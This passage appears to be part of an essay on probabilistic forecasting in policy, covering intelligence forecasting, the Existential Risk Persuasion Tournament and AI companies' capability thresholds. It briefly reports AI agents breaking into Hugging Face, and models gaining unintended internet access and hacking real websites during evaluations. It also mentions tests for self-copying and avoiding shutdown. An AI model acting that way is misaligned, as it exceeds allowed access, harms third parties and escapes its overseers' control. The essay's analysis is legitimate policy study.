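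American intelligence agencies have been punished both for missing a threat and for overestimating one. They failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001, and a year later they wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Tetlock and Mellers argued in 2011 that agencies swing between the two errors because critics attack whichever one they made last. A Brier score removes this bias because it penalises equal overestimates and underestimates equally. But analysts will respond to the score only if their superiors care more about it than about the latest scandal.

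Scoring can also threaten people who have risen through their reputation for expertise. One interviewee called crowd forecasting a "disruptive analytic method" because it gives a junior analyst's view as much weight as a senior one's. Cosmic Bazaar's anonymity was one answer, since it let a senior official be wrong without colleagues finding out. The fear may be exaggerated, as senior analysts in the Canadian unit were better than junior ones at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Some analysts also thought little of the exercise, and one told Samotin and colleagues that the market had looked like a pastime for bored people "who did not have an actual job".

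In Britain, officials may remove numbers from a briefing before it reaches a minister. The former Treasury official describes working with ministers who could not read a graph properly, and says that a senior official or the minister's private office will often send back a briefing containing a raw percentage as too technical. The American officials whom Ciocca and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted percentages, and one suggested rounding to the nearest five. Both accounts may be true, because many of the Americans worked with intelligence every day, while a minister may see a forecast for a minute between meetings. Ciocca and colleagues seem to have used the same 25 interviews as Samotin and colleagues, so the two American reports are not independent evidence.

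The questions that are easiest to score are seldom the ones leaders ask. IARPA needed hundreds of questions that would have clear answers within months, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* criticises these questions as easy to score at the expense of relevance to policy. A president who wants to know whether sanctions will make Iran more willing to negotiate gets little help from the probability that the euro will fall below $1.20. One interviewee thought the tools had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". According to the former Treasury official, senior people often do not know which risks to watch, and would rather have help finding the right questions than a precise answer to one of them.

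Karger and colleagues suggest breaking a large question into a cluster of smaller ones whose answers will be known soon. To learn whether AI will badly disrupt office work by 2040, for example, they would ask about several early signs, each related to that outcome but not to one another. Forecasts of these signs can be scored, but somebody still has to judge how strongly each sign is related to the 2040 outcome, and that judgment is hard to score.

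Another interviewee argued that most important decisions do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. This is often true, but the two states would have decided differently at 5% and at 12%. An official therefore needs to know roughly what probability would change the decision before dismissing a more precise forecast.

Many interviewees thought that a single powerful supporter could overcome most of these obstacles. If a cabinet member asked to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing, analysts would have a reason to include it, though that demand may end when the supporter leaves office. Sixty percent of interviewees favored requiring analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, but others feared that this would become a formality.

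More accurate forecasts would not remove these obstacles, though they are quickly becoming easier to get. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest in August 2026. An agency may soon be able to get good probabilities on thousands of questions without recruiting any forecasters, but its officials will still have to want them. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a RAND proposal, would build forecasting into methods that agencies already use, such as planning for several scenarios or asking a "red team" to argue the other side.

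### Forecasts shared between governments

Everyone Samotin and colleagues interviewed favoured letting allies join a forecasting platform. The Lowy Institute's *Wanna bet* suggests a closed market for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An analyst could base a bet on a secret source without revealing it, and the price would reflect evidence that no single agency held. The Good Judgment Project used the same reasoning when it adjusted for forecasters having seen different evidence.

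Allies sometimes doubt one another's warnings. From late 2021, American and British officials warned that Russia might soon invade Ukraine, and they published an unusual amount of intelligence to support this. Many French and German officials remained doubtful until the invasion began in February 2022. France's top general said afterwards that his country's services had expected the likely losses to deter Russia. The false claims about Iraq had also made some Europeans wary of American intelligence. A joint record of scored forecasts might have helped them judge how far to trust the Americans.

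Rival governments would find it harder to use such a platform. A government could enter false forecasts to mislead the others, and would lose only points. Each would also worry that its honest forecasts would reveal what its spies knew. A public tournament of independent experts avoids both problems, but it cannot draw on the secret evidence that these governments may consider most important.

### Finding the disagreement in the room

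The former Treasury official thinks forecasters care too much about accuracy. In the official's view, probabilities are useful mainly because they stop people from hiding behind words like "perhaps", and they are most valuable when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. Decision-makers do not care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, but they may make better decisions once they know where their advisers disagree and why.

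Members of Kent's board, for example, were up to 60 percentage points apart on how likely the Soviet bloc was to attack Yugoslavia, and they found out only because a diplomat happened to ask. If they had written down their probabilities before agreeing on a phrase, they could have argued about the evidence instead. This would have cost nothing, and because nobody would have had to score them, it would have avoided some of the fears that make officials resist forecasting tournaments.

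But exposing a disagreement does not settle it. In 2011 President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from about 40% to 95%. According to the journalist Mark Bowden's *The Finish*, Obama concluded that the odds were about even, ordered a raid that found bin Laden there, and later complained that the numbers had disguised the uncertainty instead of clarifying it.

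Obama needed to know why the estimates differed. If the adviser who said 95% had evidence that the others lacked, Obama should have moved towards that figure. If they all had the same evidence, the spread showed how much the estimates depended on judgment, and the advisers' past forecasting scores would have helped him decide whose judgment to trust. Without a record of scored forecasts, decision-makers have to rely on advisers' rank and confidence instead.

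Negotiators from rival governments could try the same exercise before discussing limits on a dangerous technology. If each side wrote down its estimate of the risk, they might learn whether they disagreed about the danger or only about who should do more to reduce it. But unlike Kent's colleagues, they could gain by lying. A government that wanted the other side to make most of the concessions could claim to see little danger. If the forecast concerned a catastrophe decades away, nobody could score it soon enough to expose the bluff.

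## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: seeking one estimate of extinction risk

Even people with no reason to bluff may disagree about a catastrophe that is decades away. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the risk of human extinction and offered them money for persuading one another.

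Two years before the tournament, the philosopher Toby Ord published estimates of existential risks in *The Precipice*, and many people quoted them because few other estimates existed. Ezra Karger, who ran the tournament with Philip Tetlock and others, wanted to know whether other experts would give similar figures. He describes the project in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

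### Four months of argument

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Every participant estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered some of the 45 questions about nearer events.

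There were four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They could then revise them.
3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to revise its own.

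Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words. The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

### How far apart they ended

These were the median estimates for 2100. The figures for all causes together come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and Karger gave the others in the interview.

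| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | almost the same |

For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that subject. There were only about ten nuclear specialists, so their median could easily have been different.

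The two groups agreed about the risks from natural causes, such as asteroids, for which scientists have long records. If the experts exaggerated every danger, they would have exaggerated these risks too, so something else must explain why the groups disagreed about AI.

The experts and superforecasters largely agreed on how capable AI would become. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the experts expected one by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2–3%. Participants who worried less about AI were more confident that developers would make it share human values, and that governments and companies would decline to use dangerous systems.

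People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. A general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is would explain this better than knowledge of AI would.

The wording of the questions may also have mattered. In the institute's separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the experts and superforecasters differed on the risk of extinction by AI by a factor of only eight, so an effect far smaller than a millionfold could produce that gap.

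### Why few minds changed

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The tournament therefore failed at the second of the five steps from an estimate to a decision, in which each party believes the estimate. This happened even though the participants had none of the rivalry that divides governments.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that they usually waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the argument by then. They described their team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

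The people who took part may also have held firmer views than most. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not real. If they had joined, the gap between the two groups might have been wider.

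The tournament's organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

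### Questions that nobody can score

Brier scores give forecasters no reason to be honest about extinction. Suppose humanity survives to 2100 and somebody scores the two medians for extinction by AI:

Experts: (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009

Superforecasters: (0.0038 − 0)² = 0.000014

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody is left to score them. Whenever humanity survives, the lower forecast gets the better score. So a forecaster who cares only about her score should answer 0%, whatever she believes.

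Prediction markets have the same problem, because nobody can collect winnings after extinction. A sceptic could instead lend money now to a worried person, who would repay it with interest in 2100 if humanity survived. But somebody who sees a 3% chance of extinction over 77 years should offer only about 0.04 percentage points of extra interest a year, and somebody who sees a 0.38% chance should offer about 0.005. Nobody could detect that difference in the interest on a private loan, because the lender worries far more about ordinary default.

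### Rewarding forecasts of other people's forecasts

The tournament's bonuses relied partly on a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed for questions like these in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median answer, and award larger prizes for closer predictions. They can score everyone as soon as the answers are in, even if the question is about the year 2100.

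If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, she should predict that their estimate will match what she believes. The method therefore rewards honesty only if she trusts the other team to be accurate.

The paper illustrates this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If everyone answers 0, nobody can gain by working harder alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to do the work too. The method therefore needs people with good track records.

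It could also discourage people from using information that only they have. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other team will miss it. Large teams reduce this problem. If 50 people on the other team each have a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 online volunteers, who forecast end-of-month outcomes such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In a third group, a lottery decided the prizes. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which took account of the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the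 group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy.

An hour's research helped with these questions, because anyone can look up last week's oil price. It is much less clear that even a hundred hours would bring anyone closer to the true chance of extinction by AI. If not, the two teams may settle on any number that stands out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and they point out that the tournament's published medians now stand out. A second tournament might produce more agreement simply because everyone had read the results of the first, and governments could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

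The participants who best predicted the others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower figures, because people with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, whether or not those opinions are right.

### The first answers

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

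They also underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
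| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Anyone who had said 50% to all four would have done better than either group.

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts' forecasts were further off. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

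The individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the rule that trends would continue.

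The institute found no relationship between how accurate people had been on the 38 questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. A government therefore could not choose between 3% and 0.38% by picking the most accurate forecasters from either group.

The superforecasters' poor results on AI give some people who saw little risk a reason to raise their estimates, because they had expected progress to slow down and faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The results do not show how far those estimates should rise, since somebody can be badly wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it will not kill everyone. The experts' better forecasts of test scores also do not show that they understand how AI would behave once it was far more capable than people.

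The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Looking for the questions that divide the two sides

If the tournament's format was to blame for the lack of agreement, a smaller and more intensive exercise should have produced more of it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes one that the institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recruited through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

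This time they forecast existential catastrophe, which included a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with persuasion. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said one reason was that politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap either.

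The participants then looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance of happening, so they expected to stay almost exactly where they were:

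If it happens (1%): estimate rises to 1%

If it does not (99%): estimate falls to about 0.09%

The worried experts would have become less worried if years passed without such a finding. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

This is an average over what people expected in 2023, and a surprise could change their views much more. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would influence them. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closer to that kind of evidence than anything the sceptics had seen when they answered.

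The two sides agreed much more about the long run. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The worried experts saw a 40% chance that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or severely reduce well-being, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. They disagreed mostly about timing. The worried experts' median estimate of the year by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

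This reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that things usually change slowly, while the worried experts started from what humans did to other large mammals, many of which died out after humans, the more intelligent species, arrived. Both starting points are sensible, and no test result due by 2030 could show which one applies to AI.

Both sides also said they would change their estimates if people they respected changed theirs. That may be reasonable, since those people might have learned something new. It also means opinion within each group could stay the same for years and then shift quickly, with little new evidence about AI itself.

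### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the tournament was the best exercise of its kind, but that policymakers should ignore its estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, a sound theory or a good track record. They argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have none of these.

Past cases are less useful for forecasting when events are less alike. Coin tosses are nearly identical, and insurers can tolerate an estimate of car accidents that is off by a fifth. Comparable cases are harder to find in politics. Before 2015 no country had left the euro, but Tetlock suggested that forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution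 and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Forecasters have much less theory to draw on for AI than for asteroids. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match humans by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but this assumption is shaky, and the method doesn't address whether people would stay in control. The explanations participants wrote during the tournament are mostly informal speculation. In one scenario, AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

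That leaves the forecaster's record, and here the critics rely on their comparison of a perfect forecaster with one who never goes below 1%. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. Suppose somebody grades them with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In rough figures:

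Average advantage of the perfect forecaster = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Random variation in an average score after N forecasts = √(0.1 ÷ N)

After 10 million forecasts, the random variation is also 0.0001, so luck can easily hide the advantage. After 100 million, the variation is about 0.00003, and the advantage becomes clear. With the Brier score, the advantage shrinks to about 0.000001 because squaring makes small errors even smaller, which is why they give a figure of a trillion forecasts.

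An overall score therefore hides the fault, but there are easier ways to find it. One is to look only at events that the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance but that are really far rarer. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 questions about very rare events would be enough to cast serious doubt on her forecasts. Exposing someone who never went below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, which is still far fewer than a hundred million.

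Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that such skill would carry over. A forecaster who had predicted freak floods and bank failures well might still know nothing about AI.

They also suspect that forecasters err on the high side. Many AI researchers chose their career because they thought AI would change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting it. Scoring may push in the same direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is probably 0.01%, but sees one chance in ten that it is really 5%:

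0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = about 0.5%

The forecaster can expect her best score by answering 0.5%, although the critics think her real belief is closer to 0.01%. But a government that wants to compare expected losses needs the 0.5% figure, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the risk is 5%.

### Three replies

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty might count against their position as well as for it. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They argue that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they deliberately leave aside the ways forecasters might underestimate the danger. This is a good rule for most laws, but it is weaker when a mistake might be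 irreversible and the people endangered have not accepted the risk.

They would prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. The same reader replied that these policies should also be good enough if it turns out to be high.

Karger replies to sceptics of forecasting that officials who debate existential risk already rely on estimates, but rarely state them. In the earlier example of two states, a government that will not give up 10 to remove a possible loss of 100 is acting as if the risk were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor hint at their own estimate. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, which they say is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. That would put an optimist's limit at about 0.015%, or one twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' median.

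The reply does not work against a government that rejects a restriction because it cannot justify the measure to the public, whatever it privately thinks the risk is. But ministers who say the danger is too speculative to act on should be able to say how large the risk would have to be before they would act.

The third reply is that forecasters can be scored on nearer events that bear on the risk. The critics largely agree, and would like forecasts of what AI can do and of its effects on jobs and military spending, provided the questions measure something important. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The fine print defined matching human intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought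 policymakers could learn very little from it.

To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and ended up with 75 questions meant to be informative about the risk. Such questions can show who understands the next few years, but judging by the 5% in the 2023 exercise, they probably won't bring the two sides to agree about the rest of the century.

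### When the gap matters

Some decisions depend heavily on which group is right. The economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers of what scientists might discover, and the result changes considerably depending on which group's forecasts are used. Karger advises testing a decision with both sets of forecasts. If both lead to the same choice, there is no need to decide which group is right.

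The two states with dangerous projects can try this. Restraint costs each of them 10. If it would remove the whole risk of extinction by AI, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 10 divided by the loss:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Restraint is worthwhile above | At 0.38% (superforecasters) | At 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 1% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

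The two estimates lead to different decisions only in the middle row. Two states that both put the loss at 10,000 could agree on restraint even if one believed the experts and the other believed the superforecasters, just as the asteroid centres could act on different estimates that were all above 1%. One sceptic in the 2023 exercise thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and so justified the same policy.

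This depends on how much restraint would reduce the risk. If it reduced the risk by only a tenth, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher, and two states that put the loss at 10,000 would disagree again.

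## Forecasts in the decisions of AI companies and their regulators

AI companies decide every few months whether to train, use or release a more capable model, so they cannot wait for experts and superforecasters to agree on the level of risk over the rest of the century. The leading companies have mostly avoided this disagreement by tying their precautions to what a model can do rather than to the probability that it will cause a catastrophe.

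Governments use probabilities more openly. British officials rank national threats by likelihood and impact, but leave out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this excludes the new risks from advanced AI, though some forecasts now put them well above the likelihood limit. A high rank doesn't guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not allow for a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms can spread.

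### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues compare the tests for that capability to tripwires, because a company can decide who will respond and how without predicting when the response will be needed. An executive who expects dangerous AI next year and one who expects it in 2050 can accept the same promise, since neither has to take the precaution until a model reaches the threshold.

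OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The aim is to prevent severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model with "High" capability makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release one without strong safeguards. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI promises safeguards even during development.

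Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and one is for AI that automates research. Google DeepMind has similar "critical capability levels".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets each company define its own tiers of risk. Companies must define the tiers by capability but may add estimates of risk. They must also estimate when they will reach the next tier, and may give this estimate as a probability distribution or draw on forecasts pooled with other companies. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

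| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capability | Capability | Mainly capability, in tiers that each company defines |
| Who judges | Executives, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, usually with outside evaluators, under the EU's AI Office |
| If rivals are less careful | May relax its safeguards | Does not promise to follow its own advice to the industry | Each company answers for its own models |

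The companies set different triggers even for the same danger. AI research reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, for several months, a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate that researchers sustained before AI gave them much help. If progress tripled, Anthropic might cross its threshold while OpenAI was still below its own. Each company also has a second test, based on whether AI can do its researchers' work. According to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, there is no reliable way to confirm that a developer has crossed a threshold.

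A capability trigger still depends on a forecast. OpenAI had to judge that a model able to help a novice make a known biological weapon would make attacks significantly more likely, and it will also have to judge when safeguards have reduced that risk enough. It gives no probability for either judgment, so nobody can score their accuracy.

### The Astra trigger

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any internal work on the model that did not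 yet meet the new requirements.

After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 1 September). It released the model within days, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

The trigger therefore quickly changed what a company did. It is less clear whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. In 2025 it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August it paused only the work that failed the new security requirements. OpenAI kept its promise if those requirements were the missing safeguards, but it wrote them itself while it had a valuable product waiting. The space agencies, which had nothing to sell, gave themselves similar freedom when they put off planning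 a mission against 2024 YR4.

OpenAI also did not give a probability, and an evaluator might say "cannot rule out" at 2% or at 40%. Even 2% can justify a delay. For example, if a delay costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage from an unprotected Critical model, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that damage is above 1%. Without OpenAI's figures, other companies cannot tell how cautious it was or copy its standard.

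### Grading the danger in words

Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and grades the risks in words. In February 2026 it judged the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research to be "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its judgment. This does not mean METR thought the risk was high.

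In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers cannot tell whether the estimate rose from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 3%. In 1951, Sherman Kent found the same problem in intelligence estimates.

The August report came close to providing a number. It divided the risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. Suppose "low" means anywhere from 1% to 10% for both the probability and the share:

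Lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the harm

Highest: 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the harm

Two readers who accept the whole argument could therefore disagree by a factor of 100. Publishing a range for each part would at least show them where they disagree.

Better numbers would need better evidence, but the evidence is getting harder to interpret. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". By August it was even less confident about an internal model called Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice everything that went wrong. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006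 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only during a review that followed similar trouble at OpenAI.

Companies also change the thresholds. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy. The July version clarified that AI could make research dramatically faster without crossing the threshold, provided that other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate steady. Anthropic argues that a steady rate gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. That may be right, but a company is only weakly constrained by a threshold it can redefine as it gets close. Mowshowitz still takes such policies seriously but no longer expects companies to follow them exactly. He expects companies to change a threshold they have crossed if the model seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model is technically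 below the threshold. He thinks they have mostly made good decisions so far, but if-then commitments were supposed to reduce the need to trust companies' judgment.

### What a company does when its rivals do not stop

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it withdrew that unconditional promise. It argued that if one careful company paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

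The new policy has three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show this, it will at least match their precautions, and delay until it does.
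- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

The second promise resembles the choice in a coordination game. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are five competitors and it is independently 90% sure of each, it can be only 59% sure of all five. Each new competitor makes the condition harder to meet.

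None of the promises requires a company to delay when several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a close race can be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but a rival can't rely on that.

OpenAI has a similar exception. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that such conditions loosen commitments. A company can lower its standards because a competitor was careless, but it is rarely obliged to do anything in response to a competitor's caution.

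For example, in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, Anthropic reported that it was not slowing development broadly. It had no plans to release Model 2 but was using it heavily for its own work. An analyst told Axios that this could let Anthropic reach human-level AI first. OpenAI's trigger was for hacking ability, which is not among Anthropic's four thresholds, so Anthropic would have found no matching rule in its own policy even if it had wanted to follow OpenAI's example.

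Governments could make the triggers binding. According to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But requiring each company to publish a framework does not give them a common trigger. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for the same set of imagined crises, including what would make them act. Each would then know what the others intended, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

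The bond may matter more than the registry, because most players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment who did not know the threshold broke their public pledges. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because vagueness gives them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

### From capabilities to probabilities

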